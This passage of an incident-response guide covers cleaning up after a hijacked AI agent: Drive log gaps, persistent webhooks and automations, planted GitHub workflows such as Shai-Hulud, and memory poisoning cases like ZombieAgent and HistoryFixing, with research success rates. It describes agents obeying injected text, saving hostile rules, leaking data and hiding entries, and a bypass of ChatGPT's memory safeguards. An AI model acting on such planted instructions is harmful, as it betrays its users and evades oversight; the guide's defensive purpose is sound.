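Removing a permission stops the attacker from opening the file again, but it doesn't delete copies the attacker has already made. If an outsider copies a Google document into their own Drive, they own the copy, and the victim can't see or delete it. Owners can stop viewers from downloading, printing and copying a file, but Google concedes that owners can't prevent people from sharing the contents in other ways. For example, a viewer could photograph the screen.

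Responders can still use access records to estimate how much the attacker took. If the log shows that the outside account viewed or downloaded 37 of the 400 files in the example, the attacker got at least 37 files and at most 400. Whether the true number is near 37 depends on how much access the log didn't record.

Google records most downloads, and it records a `Source Copy` event with the copy type "External" when someone copies a file out of the organisation. But several kinds of access leave a different record in the Drive log, or none:

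- If an application reads a file through Google's API, the log shows "Item content accessed" and not a view or a download. A search for downloads alone would miss a thief who used the agent's stolen token.
- The Drive log leaves out bulk exports through Google Takeout, which have a log of their own.
- It also leaves out Drive files that someone attached to a message in Gmail, so responders have to check the sent mail.
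- Nobody's printing of a document in one of Google's own formats appears as a print event.

How much the log shows about a reader depends on the type of share. If the agent shared a file with a named account, the log shows that account when it opens the file. Someone who uses an "anyone with the link" share appears as anonymous, and Google doesn't log internet addresses for outsiders. Several anonymous views could therefore be one attacker or several harmless readers who got the link from an employee. Microsoft's documentation is less clear. One page says that access through Anyone links can't be audited, but another lists an `AnonymousLinkUsed` event, so the log can probably show that someone used a link but not who.

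Google logs the words a user searches for in Drive, including through its API, so repeated searches for "password" or "payroll" under the agent's name suggest which files the attacker wanted. Those files deserve attention first, and anyone whose passwords or keys were in them should change them even if the log shows no download.

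## How do webhooks and automated workflows keep sending data out?

A webhook is an instruction in a connected service to send a message to a web address whenever a given event happens. Companies use webhooks for routine jobs, such as posting in a chat channel when a customer pays. If a hijacked agent creates one for an attacker, the service keeps sending messages to the attacker's address after the user removes the agent. The attacker doesn't have to come back for new data, as they would for each new version of a shared file.

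### From a changed file to the attacker's server

Suppose a hijacked agent has added a webhook to a private GitHub repository:

1. A developer edits a file and pushes the change, which means uploading it to GitHub.
2. GitHub checks the repository's webhooks and finds one that covers "push" events.
3. GitHub sends a description of the change to the web address stored with that webhook.
4. The server at that address acknowledges the message, and GitHub records the delivery.

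The server that receives a webhook's messages never signs in to GitHub, so responders have no session to end and no token to revoke. Whoever creates the webhook can add a secret, but the secret only lets the receiver check that a message came from GitHub and doesn't limit who can receive the messages.

Some messages contain much more than others. In GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization webhooks*, the example message about an issue (a bug report or task) includes the issue's text. According to Google's *Notifications for resource changes*, a Drive message about a file has no body. Its headers identify the file and may show the kind of change, such as to its contents or permissions. An attacker would learn that someone had edited a merger plan but would need a working token or shared access to read it.

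### Incoming webhooks

An incoming webhook works in the opposite direction, letting an outside program post into a service. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* describes a web address that belongs to one channel and contains a secret. The webhook company Svix explains that anyone with the address can post in that channel without signing in, but can't read the channel's messages.

A leaked incoming webhook address therefore doesn't leak data by itself, but it lets an attacker message employees. In older research, the security company LevelBlue found 130,989 results for Slack webhook addresses in GitHub's public code, most of them complete. It warned that attackers could use these addresses to persuade people to install a malicious Slack app, which could then take data. If an AI agent reads the channel, the attacker's message could also carry an indirect prompt injection.

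A Slack webhook address can't be used to delete messages, so the attacker's messages should still be in the channel unless someone removed them another way. They appear under the name of the app that owns the webhook, so responders can see which address to replace. Slack searches for leaked addresses and revokes them, but responders shouldn't wait for that.

### Subscriptions that expire

Many outgoing webhooks from Google and Microsoft expire after a limited time. An application needs a valid access token to renew one, so cutting off the application's access eventually stops the messages.

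Applications can use an interface called Microsoft Graph to subscribe to changes in Microsoft 365 mail, files and chats, and to employees' conversations with Copilot. Microsoft's *Set up notifications for changes in resource data* describes basic notifications, which contain only the ID of the changed item, and rich notifications, which include the data. A subscription to Outlook messages can last up to seven days, or one day if it uses rich notifications. Most Teams subscriptions can last up to three days, and OneDrive and SharePoint subscriptions can last just over 29 days.

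The application must also present a valid token from time to time, whatever the subscription's expiry date. According to Microsoft's *Reduce missing subscriptions and change notifications*, messages may continue for a while after an administrator withdraws the application's permission, and then they pause. The application can restart them if it regains access before the subscription expires. A vendor's server that renews every subscription under its name could therefore revive one that an attacker had added. Administrators should list the subscriptions before reapproving a blocked application.

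A Global Administrator using a tool with the `Subscription.Read.All` permission can list the subscriptions of every application and user. An ordinary user with the same tool sees only the subscriptions for their own account. Microsoft lists the application's ID, the creator's ID, the expiry date and the receiving address for each subscription.

Many of these entries will be legitimate. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes an AI connector that subscribes to a user's new messages as soon as the user connects. Its server then renews the subscription. Responders should compare the receiving address with the one the vendor says it uses, since an attacker using the vendor's stolen token would create subscriptions under the same application ID.

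Google's mail notifications contain only the user's email address and a number marking a point in the mailbox's history, according to Google's *Push Notifications*. To read the new mail, an application has to make another request with a valid token. The application must also renew the notifications at least every seven days.

Google Drive's notification subscriptions last up to 24 hours for a single file and seven days for all changes, according to the integration company Nango. If a user's account created the subscription, only that user can stop it, and only through the same application. Google documents no way to list subscriptions, so responders may have to wait for them to expire, which should take at most seven days after responders revoke the last token that could renew them. The wait does little harm because the messages contain no file content.

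### Webhooks that stay until someone deletes them

Webhooks in GitHub, Slack and Salesforce have no fixed expiry date. Revoking the agent's token doesn't reliably stop them, so responders have to find and remove each one.

In GitHub, repository webhooks are under the repository's Settings > Webhooks, and organisation webhooks are on a similar page in the organisation's settings. Responders need to check both. An administrator can deactivate or delete a webhook, but GitHub's *Disabling webhooks* warns that nobody can restore a deleted one, so it is better to deactivate it first, as with a mailbox rule.

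GitHub's delivery records are unusually helpful because they can include the exact message the attacker received, along with its time and the server's reply. Responders should save these records before deleting the webhook.

A script that lists webhooks through GitHub's API can miss some. Users can't list webhooks that OAuth apps created, and OAuth apps can't list one another's, so the agent's own webhook might be missing. Responders should also search the audit log for `hook.create` and for `hook.config_changed`, since an attacker could redirect an old, trusted webhook to a new address. GitHub lists both events in an older edition of its documentation.

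A GitHub App also has its own webhook, which the app's owner can deactivate but not delete. If the agent's vendor owns the app, the customer has to uninstall it or ask the vendor to act.

Slack keeps incoming webhooks and bot users active after an administrator deactivates the member who installed them. But according to the University of Michigan's *Slack* support page, removing a workspace administrator also deactivates the apps they installed, and Slack doesn't warn the remaining members. Administrators should therefore check the list of installed apps after removing someone. Slack apps can also receive workspace events at their own address, and uninstalling the app stops those deliveries.

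Salesforce's version, the outbound message, sends chosen fields from a record to an outside address when the record meets certain conditions. Administrators can find these messages in Setup and should check whether any include a session ID, since the receiver may be able to use it to make requests to Salesforce.

### Automations with their own connections

Users can build automations in Microsoft's Power Automate, Google's Apps Script, or Zapier, an independent service that links other companies' applications. An automation has a trigger, such as a new email or a time of day, followed by one or more actions. The user approves access to each account once, and the tool stores that approval as a connection.

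Automated workflows can do more damage than a simple notification. A workflow can use the connection that the user approved to read each new attachment and copy it to an outside storage account. It runs on the automation tool's servers, so it keeps working after the user uninstalls the agent that built it. An Apps Script program may also keep reading mail after a password reset.

Automations can also keep data flowing past an expiry date. Google doesn't renew Drive notifications automatically, but a scheduled script can create a new one every day, so responders need to look for scheduled scripts before relying on an expiry date.

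An attacker may instead have built the automation in their own Zapier account and connected the victim's mailbox to it. The victim's Zapier account, if they have one, would show nothing unusual. Responders would find only an OAuth grant to Zapier in the mailbox's list of connected applications, where the familiar name might look harmless. They should ask the victim about every such grant and revoke any the victim doesn't recognise.

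Once responders find a suspicious automation, they should turn it off and save its definition and run history. They can then delete it and revoke its connections at each provider. Deleting only the automation may leave a connection that another automation could use.

### Where each one appears, and whether disabling the user stops it

| Mechanism | Owner | Lifetime | Where to find it | Does it stop when the user is disabled? |
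|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph subscription | The application, for a user or for itself | One day to about 29 days for mail and files | A request to Graph by a Global Administrator | Usually after a delay; one based on the application's own permissions can continue |
| Gmail notification | The user, through an application | Seven days | Google documents no list; check the user's OAuth grants | The application can't renew it without a valid token |
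| Google Drive notification | The user, through an application | One day for a file, seven for all changes | Google documents no list; check the user's OAuth grants | The application can't renew it without a valid token |
| GitHub webhook | The repository or organisation | Until someone deletes it | Settings > Webhooks | No |
| Slack incoming webhook | The Slack app | Until someone deletes it or removes the app | The app's settings | Often not |
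| Salesforce outbound message | The organisation | Until someone deactivates or deletes it | Setup | Don't assume so |
| Power Automate flow | The user who built it, and any co-owners | Until someone turns it off | The user's list of flows; the Power Platform admin center | Steps that use the user's connection fail once the provider refuses its token; others can continue |
| Apps Script trigger | The user who created it | Until someone deletes it | The user's triggers page in Apps Script | Probably, because it runs as that user; delete it anyway |
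| Zapier automation | The user's Zapier account | Until someone turns it off | The Zapier account | Not necessarily, because Zapier has its own accounts |
| GitHub workflow | The repository | Until someone deletes or disables it | The `.github/workflows` folder on every branch; the Actions tab | Usually not |

### Workflow files and the Shai-Hulud worm

A GitHub workflow is a file in a repository that tells GitHub to run commands after an event such as a push. Developers use workflows to test and publish software, which often requires passwords and keys. GitHub stores these as repository secrets, which workflows in that repository can use. An attacker who can add a workflow can therefore steal secrets that the agent or user can't read directly. Once the file is in the repository, the workflow can run without the attacker's stolen token.

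The best-known case is Shai-Hulud, a worm that began spreading in September 2025 through packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 500 infected packages. When a developer installed one, the worm searched the computer for credentials and used any npm credentials it found to infect other packages. According to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025), the worm also used any GitHub token it found to add a workflow to every repository the token could reach.

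The workflow sent the repository's secrets to an address at webhook.site, a public service that receives webhook messages. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 226 of these workflow files and 46 affected users between 15 and 16 September. It found 278 leaked secrets, 188 from the workflows and 90 from infected computers. Half were temporary GitHub tokens that expired when the workflow finished. Of the other 139, 37 still worked when GitGuardian checked.

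ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) explains that webhook.site soon deactivated the receiving address because it had reached the free plan's limit of 100 requests. The secrets were still exposed, because the workflow had also printed them in GitHub's logs in a lightly disguised form, and anyone who could read those logs could recover them.

CISA advised organisations to block connections to webhook.site, rotate all developer credentials and check repository webhooks and secrets. Blocking the site could stop the malware on a developer's computer from reaching it, but not the workflow, which ran on GitHub's machines, outside the company's network.

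The worm put its workflow on a separate branch (a parallel copy of the project's files) named "shai-hulud". The workflow would run again only if someone pushed to a branch containing it, so in most repositories it probably stole the secrets once and then sat idle. Responders still had to find and delete it, and searching only the main branch would have missed it.

The second wave, in November 2025, gave attackers more durable access. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud V2 Poses Risk to NPM Supply Chain* reports more than 700 infected packages, over 27,000 malicious repositories and about 14,000 exposed secrets across 487 organisations. This version also registered the infected computer as a self-hosted runner, a machine that runs a repository's GitHub workflows. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers could then run commands on the computer by opening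 a discussion on GitHub. Changing the developer's passwords wouldn't prevent this.

Cleaning up after the second wave means stopping the runner on the computer, deleting its files, removing its registration from GitHub and deleting the `discussion.yaml` workflow. On Linux, the security company Sysdig found the runner in a folder named `.dev-env` in the user's home directory. Responders should finish the cleanup before issuing new credentials, because an attacker who still controls the computer could steal those too.

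### Other planted workflows

A similar campaign, GhostAction, came before Shai-Hulud. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Workflows Attack Affects Hundreds of Repos, Thousands of Secrets*, GitGuardian noticed a malicious GhostAction workflow on 2 September 2025 in FastUUID, a project that GitGuardian used. TAG Security's *The GhostAction Github Workflow Injection* gives the totals as 327 user accounts, 817 repositories and 3,325 stolen secrets. GitGuardian posted warnings in 573 of the repositories, and StepSecurity reports that nobody detected any malicious package releases from the campaign.

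Attacks have since become faster. VPN Central's *Megalodon campaign hit 5,500 GitHub repos with malicious CI/CD workflows* describes how an attacker changed 5,561 repositories in about six hours on 18 May 2026, using false author names that looked like those of routine maintenance programs. No team could review changes by hand at that speed, but one search for recently changed workflow files would find them.

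In October 2026, attackers used a variant of GhostAction to add a file, `security-audit.yml`, to GitHub repositories. The file was disguised as a security check but stole credentials. It also searched each repository's full history, so it could find a key a developer had deleted years earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* says two accounts added the file to hundreds of repositories, but the security company Socket found it in tens of thousands. The magazine doesn't explain the gap, though copies of the affected projects may account for some of it. A day later, the file was still on the main branches of the repositories Socket examined, where ordinary work could trigger it again.

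Disabling compromised code without removing it can just postpone the problem. Workflows often call ready-made components, which GitHub calls actions. Two of these contained malicious code from a related campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, and went offline on 18 May 2026. They came back on 16 September with the code still in them. According to SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks*, any workflow that called them by version tag would run that code again, and many such workflows run daily. Zanki's *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that thousands of repositories were exposed. Their owners hadn't changed anything in the meantime, but could have avoided the second exposure by removing the calls or tying them to a specific version from before the attack.

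### Did a hijacked agent plant any of these?

None of these reports describes a hijacked AI agent planting a workflow. The attackers used stolen tokens and compromised accounts. The closest case is the Drift breach, in which the attacker set up workflows in Salesloft's GitHub account, but nobody has reported that Drift itself created them.

An agent with permission to change workflow files could leave the same thing behind, and responders would remove it the same way. These worms also search the places where developers keep many of an agent's credentials. SC Media's *IronWorm malware, similar to Shai-Hulud, hits 57 projects across 9 organizations* describes malware that stole keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and several other AI services.

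The IronWorm attacker also labelled some malicious changes as Claude's work and backdated them by as much as 13 years. GitHub's logs showed that these changes came from a compromised user account, which had made 57 malicious changes. Anyone can write a false author name or date into a change, so a responder who finds "Claude" beside a strange workflow shouldn't conclude that an agent was hijacked. The record of which account pushed the change, and when, is much better evidence.

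## Can a clean reinstall of the agent be compromised again?

A clean reinstall can be compromised again because an AI agent acts on text it reads while it works, and much of that text is stored outside the program. The vendor keeps the assistant's memory with the user's account, the mail service keeps the emails, and the browser keeps its history. Reinstalling the assistant replaces none of these, so a user can delete a hijacked assistant, install a fresh copy from the official store, sign in, and find that the new copy still acts for the attacker.

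Because agents are open to indirect prompt injection, a sentence in any of these places can have the same effect as a stored setting.

### Text that waits and text that loads every time

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this persistence by how the hostile text gets back to the model. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text sits in a document, email or calendar entry and takes effect only when the agent fetches that item, perhaps because the user asked about a related subject. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, worked this way. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in long-term memory, and the agent loads it in every session, whatever the user asks.

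A hostile calendar entry may cause no trouble for a month, until the employee asks the assistant about that week. A hostile memory can affect the next conversation, even on a new computer.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 involved persistence, but twelve of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. Six of those twelve depended on retrieval and four didn't. Of the other two, one persisted in a code repository and the other within a single session. Many of the 36 were researchers' demonstrations, so the trend reflects what researchers have learned to do more than how often criminals do it.

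The paper's claim that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees the text will come back is true only of products that load the whole memory every time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents with long-term memory. Hermes copies its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of each session, but OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to use a search tool. A hostile note in OpenClaw's memory is therefore more like an email that the agent may or may not find. Responders need to know how their own product loads memory before they can say which conversations the note affected.

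### ZombieAgent: two rules in ChatGPT's memory

One attack on ChatGPT combined both forms. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published by a security company in January 2026, describes tests on ChatGPT with Gmail connected. In the persistence test, the user gave ChatGPT a file containing instructions that looked legitimate. ChatGPT followed them and saved two rules in its memory:

1. Whenever the user sends a message, read the attacker's email with a particular subject line and carry out its instructions.
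2. Whenever the user shares sensitive information, save it to memory.

From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's step before it answered each message, even in new chats. In the demonstration, that step leaked private data. Radware also showed that a false memory could do harm without leaking anything. After Radware changed the medical history stored for a user, ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice.

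Cleaning up after this attack requires deleting the email, the rules saved in ChatGPT's memory, and the original file. If a responder deleted only the email, the attacker could probably reactivate the first rule by sending another email with the same subject. If the responder deleted only the rules, ChatGPT might still follow the email the next time it read the inbox. And if the user shared the original file again, ChatGPT could save the rules again. The responder should also read the memory before deleting it, because the second rule would have caused ChatGPT to save the information the attacker wanted there.

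OpenAI already blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had used a connector, from opening an attacker's links from memory, and from adding data to a web address. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Its researchers got around the limit on web addresses with a list of addresses prepared in advance.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware doesn't describe what OpenAI changed, so the fix may not have deleted rules ChatGPT had already saved. Anyone who shared a suspicious file with ChatGPT between those dates should check their saved memories.

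Brodt and colleagues list two attacks from autumn 2024 that, like the later ZombieAgent, stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory. In one, the stored instructions made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from a GitHub page that the attacker controlled, so the attacker didn't need to decide in advance what the assistant should do.

### Planted browser history

An attacker can also leave false information instead of an instruction. Zenity calls its version of this attack HistoryFixing. After one click by the user or the agent, a web page can use a 16-year-old browser feature to add invented entries to the browser's history. An agent that reads the history later treats those entries as a true record of what the user did.

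The PleaseFix researchers used this technique in their demonstrations to delete Amazon servers and give an outsider access to a private GitHub repository. In Microsoft Edge, it made the agent leak the user's entire browsing history. Zenity also used planted entries to steer agents towards phishing and towards products the attacker chose. Zenity says the technique affects any browser agent with access to browsing history.

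The browser stores the history, so removing an assistant extension does not delete it. According to Zenity, the planted entries remain until the user clears the history by hand. If the browser synchronises history between devices, the user should clear it on all of them, or the entries may come back. Investigators should save a copy before the history is cleared, because it may show which page planted the entries and which sites the agent really visited.

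### How often does memory poisoning work?

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile entries in an agent's memory. Researchers report success rates from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the agent, the memory system and what they count as success.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task ran in a new session, and only the memory carried over. The only attack was one hostile instruction, placed in something the agent read in the first session. The researchers ran 93 of these sequences on each of five memory systems. Four systems stored some form of the instruction in at least 97% of runs, and the fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%.

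The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the hostile text to each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. When about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory competed with the hostile text, the attack had no later effect on a system called Letta but still affected 45% of runs on another, Memora.

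These results suggest that giving a reinstalled agent a few tasks is a poor way to check whether it is still compromised. A-MEM, the system with the highest rate of later effects in the untuned test, stored the hostile text in 99% of runs, but in more than half of them the agent never acted on it. A responder who saw normal behaviour in those runs could have wrongly concluded that the memory was clean.

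Whether a planted memory changes the agent's actions also depends on the subject of the later task. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with attacks hidden in ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. When the goal was to change the agent's actions and the model managed its own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in 6.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 97%. The full attack, from the first document to the final action, worked in 3% to 66% of cases when the later task was related to the planted memory, but in no more than 5% when it wasn't.

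The same researchers tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant stored the planted memory in 24 of them. This shows that the attack works on real products, but the success rate isn't typical, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes stored the hostile content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session in 65% of cases for Hermes and 17% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from how they write and load memory. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers pasted in the hostile text with a label instead of letting the agent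 fetch it, so the rates might differ in real use.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports corruption rates of 55% to 67% across ten agents without defences. Memory that kept the original text in whole pieces was the most vulnerable, and text from tools or other agents did more damage than text from the user. Some earlier claims that over 95% of attempts to plant a memory succeeded relied largely on idealised or controlled settings, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026).

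All these figures come from tests. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which poisoned memory had led to a destructive outbreak in a working service. Less dramatic abuse may already be happening, since Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on manipulating AI memory for profit.

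### Scheduled tasks, startup files and tool definitions

A scheduled assistant task is a saved request that runs at set times, such as "summarise my new mail every morning". Many assistants keep these tasks with the user's account, so one that an attacker has added or reworded can run again after a reinstall. None of the studies above tested planted tasks, so there is no success rate to quote. Responders can easily check for them by opening the assistant's task list and asking the user about each entry. They should pause every task, save the wording and creation date of any the user doesn't recognise, and then delete those.

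Even a scheduled task that the user created can lead to the reinstalled agent being compromised again. With a morning mail summary, the agent reads the inbox every day, often with nobody watching. It will therefore read a hostile email the next morning, when it might otherwise not have opened it for months, until a user's question led it there. It is safer to leave scheduled tasks off until someone has checked the mail they read.

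Saved instructions include the preferences a user writes for an assistant and the startup files that coding agents read when they open a project. In a controlled test that Matsuoka describes, one message caused an OpenClaw agent to write hostile instructions into its own startup file. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Some agents also save procedures. Hermes can turn a finished task into a reusable "skill" and can revise that skill after each successful run. Dash and colleagues warn that if the original task contained an attacker's step, those revisions can entrench the step further.

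At least one real attack has targeted startup settings. In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware added a startup command to `.claude/settings.json`, a settings file for Anthropic's coding agent, and a similar one to a code editor's `.vscode/tasks.json`. According to Matsuoka, the commands ran the password-stealing program again before the developer typed anything, and the malware also looked for other repositories to copy the commands into. A developer who reinstalled the agent and opened the same project would have started the malware again. The startup command was ordinary code, so the attack didn't depend on persuading the model.

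A tool definition is the description an agent reads to learn what a tool does and how to use it. It often comes from another company's server, and the user may see only part of it. Matsuoka describes experiments by Invariant Labs in which a malicious description directed an agent to read private keys and pass them on. The description could also change how the agent used a trusted tool from a different supplier. A supplier can show a harmless description when the user approves the tool and replace it later, so responders should compare the current text with the approved version. If nobody kept that version, they should remove the tool until someone has read the whole description.

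Connector settings record which services the agent can reach and what it may do there without asking. After a reinstall, these settings may come back as soon as the user signs in. Responders should check the address of every connector, remove any the user didn't add, and turn approval prompts back on.

The reinstalled program may itself contain hostile instructions. In July 2025, an attacker added a destructive instruction to version 1.84.0 of Amazon's official Q Developer extension for a code editor. Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the instruction from running, and it released version 1.85.0 without the instruction. Before reinstalling, responders should check which versions the vendor has withdrawn.

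### What to inspect before reconnecting

The stores differ by product, but a responder will usually have to check most of these:

| Store | Why it survives a reinstall | How to clean it |
|---|---|---|
| Account memory | The vendor keeps it and loads it after sign-in | Save a copy, then delete it or restore an earlier version |
| Saved instructions and startup files | They belong to the account or the project folder | Replace them with a copy from before the compromise window |
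| Scheduled tasks | The vendor often keeps them with the account | Pause them all, then delete any the user didn't create |
| Tool definitions and connectors | The tool's server supplies the definition, and the account may keep the connection | Compare them with the approved versions and remove the rest |
| Skills, add-ons and startup commands | They are in separate folders or shared repositories | Uninstall them, rebuild the environment, and replace every credential they could reach |
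| Browser history | The browser keeps it, not the extension | Save a copy, then clear it on every synchronised device |
| Mail, files and calendar entries | The connected service keeps them | Quarantine the suspect items |

Responders should check account memory on the assistant's settings page rather than rely on asking the assistant what it remembers, because the assistant may be following a hostile entry and might leave it out of its answer. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved during it, so responders should check chats and memories separately.

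To quarantine an item, a responder has to put it where the agent can't read it. Moving a hostile email to another folder usually isn't enough, since an assistant with permission to read the mailbox can generally read every folder. The responder should save the complete message to storage that no agent can access, then delete the original and empty the trash. Copies can remain in replies, forwarded messages, shared folders and colleagues' calendars. Revoking the attacker's access to a shared document doesn't remove its text, which can still affect the agent.

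A person should read the quarantined item as plain text. Giving it to an AI assistant to summarize could restart the attack, this time through the responder's own account.

The new agent can then start with empty memory, no scheduled tasks and approval prompts turned on. Connecting services one at a time makes it easier to find the source if something goes wrong. If several agents share a memory, responders should disconnect them all until the memory is clean, because an agent that is still compromised could write the hostile text back.

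### Why a text search can miss the instruction

Once responders have found a hostile email, it is worth searching the agent's memory and the rest of the mailbox for the same words, but the search can't show that nothing hostile is left.

Some text is invisible to a reader but still reaches the model. Brodt and colleagues describe instructions in the same colour as the background and special characters that don't appear on the screen. Attackers also encode text or put it inside images and audio, where a word search won't find it. Converting a document to plain text reveals text hidden by its colour, but not the contents of an image.

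Many memory systems also reword what they store, because they use a model to summarise each session. An email about forwarding invoices may become a short note about the user's preferences. Yang and colleagues therefore used a model to judge whether each entry kept all or part of the hostile text's meaning, rather than just looking for identical words.

The agent can also copy a hostile entry by acting on it, because it may save a record of what it did that contains the same instruction. In the untuned test of A-MEM, about 40% of the later retrievals that returned hostile text included at least one such copy, and 8% returned only copies. Deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place.

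Finally, a hostile entry may not contain an instruction. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that describes re-entering a password at a certain web address as standard procedure. They tested four prompt injection detectors, and the best caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Another flagged 53% of harmless texts, so a responder using it would have to review many false alarms.

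Searching by date and source works better than searching by wording. Responders can list every entry the agent created or changed during the compromise window, then ask the user which ones came from them. Entries that mention a web address, a payment destination, or a supposed approval deserve attention first. This works only if the product records when it saved each entry, and Dash and colleagues found that current agents have no robust way to track where an entry came from.

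### Rebuilding from a known-good copy

If responders can't tell which entries are hostile, they can discard the whole memory and restore a copy from before the attack. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding memory from records whose origin is known, and restoring startup instructions from signed copies that the agent can't change. Either way, responders don't have to recognise the hostile entries, which is the step most likely to fail.

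Restoring an older copy of the agent's memory loses everything the agent has learned since that copy was made. Suppose a company saved its agent's memory on 1 March, the attacker may have gained control as early as 20 March, and the company discovered the attack on 10 April. Restoring the March copy loses 40 days of memory. The first 19 days predate the possible compromise, so the company can check those entries and add them back with fairly little risk. It would have to review the other 21 days much more closely or discard them. A copy from 25 March would preserve more memory, but it might already contain the attacker's entry.

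Brodt and colleagues rate regular memory resets as difficult to set up and disruptive for users, because the assistant keeps losing continuity. They also note that a reset limits how long a compromise lasts but doesn't prevent the next one. If the hostile email is still in the inbox, the agent may save the same memory again the first time it reads the email after a reset.

Wiping the memory of one person's assistant usually loses little. The user may have a few dozen saved preferences, and retyping the ones that matter takes less time than investigating them all. Deleting entries selectively is also reasonable if the user can read and recognise every one. An agent that has spent months learning a team's procedures is harder to replace. If it can send money, publish code or delete data, wiping its whole memory is still safer than removing only the entries that look wrong, because one missed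 entry could do far more harm than losing the notes. Its owners can keep the old memory as an archive that people can read but the agent can't, and copy useful procedures back by hand after checking them.

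## How do investigators find everything the agent changed?

Connected services store rules, shares, webhooks and saved instructions in different places, and nothing marks an entry as the attacker's. Investigators have to work out which entries changed during the attack and who or what changed them.

Take an invented case. Carol Dunning runs operations at a small software company that uses Google Workspace, Slack and GitHub, and she has an assistant extension in her browser. On 12 March a colleague asks her why a stranger can edit the folder of supplier contracts. Carol has never heard of the person. To find out what else has changed, her company has to:

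1. Save the audit logs and the agent's transcripts.
2. Fix the compromise window.
3. List every connected service and every grant.
4. Search each service's audit log for events in the window.
5. List the settings that exist in each service now, and compare them with the log.

Investigators often repeat these steps, because a later search may show that the attack began earlier than they thought. If the agent is still sending data out, they shouldn't leave it running while they collect evidence. *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (Nakash, 2026) advises capturing evidence before revoking access only if doing so doesn't materially increase the risk.

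### Save the logs before they expire

Providers delete audit records on a schedule, and some of the most useful records last only a week.

| Log | How long the provider keeps it | Licence or setup |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 audit log | 180 days, or one year for the Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra records of users with an E5 licence | Up to ten years with a further add-on |
| Microsoft Entra sign-in and audit logs | 30 days | Seven days on the free edition |
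| Microsoft Graph activity logs | Not kept unless the customer exports them | Entra ID P1 or P2 |
| Google Workspace logs for Drive, Gmail, OAuth, Chat and administrators | Six months | Only some editions record individual API calls |
| Google email log search | 30 days | |
| Slack audit log | As far back as March 2018 | Enterprise plans only |
| GitHub enterprise audit log | 180 days | Enterprise accounts |
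| GitHub Git events, such as pushes and clones | Seven days | None on the Free and Team plans |
| GitHub workflow logs | 90 days by default | Up to 400 days for private repositories |

These periods come from the providers' documentation, including Microsoft's *Audit log retention policies*, Google's *Data retention and lag times* and GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. On 12 March, a seven-day log goes back only to 5 March. If the attack on Carol began on 3 March, its first two days are missing.

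In Microsoft 365, how long audit records are kept depends on the licence of the person who performed the action. If an attacker hijacked two colleagues' accounts and only one has an E5 licence, that account's mailbox records may last a year and the other's 180 days. Guests' records last 180 days. The organisation's own policies override these defaults and may have shortened the period to as little as seven days.

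Buying a better licence after the attack doesn't bring back expired records. According to Microsoft, a customer who moves from the free edition of Entra to a premium one can see at most seven days of data at first.

Administrators can't delete Google's log events or keep them for more than six months. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account therefore can't erase the log, but investigators have to export any events they will need beyond that period. An ordinary export holds up to 100,000 rows, so a busy application may need several exports, split by date.

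Google's OAuth events can take up to a few hours to appear in the logs, and Google warns that in rare cases an event may never appear. A search run an hour after the compromise is discovered could miss the newest grant, so investigators should repeat it the next day.

Access to the logs also depends on the customer's plan. Slack shows audit logs only to Enterprise customers. According to GitHub's *Investigation tools*, customers on the Free and Team plans can't see API activity or Git events. Enterprises can see more, but only if they set it up beforehand. For example, GitHub's log shows IP addresses only if an owner has turned them on. Google, by contrast, opened its Gmail logs to customers who have only its ordinary audit tool, according to *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025).

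### Save the agent's transcripts

A transcript records what the user asked, what the agent read and which actions it took. It is often the only evidence of whether the agent or the user made a particular click.

An agent's transcript can be detailed. For example, enterprises that use GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can turn on a feature that sends the prompts, responses and tool calls from each session to their own log system, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). A tool call is an action that the agent asks another program to carry out, such as opening a file. GitHub cuts off any record longer than one megabyte and marks it `truncated`.

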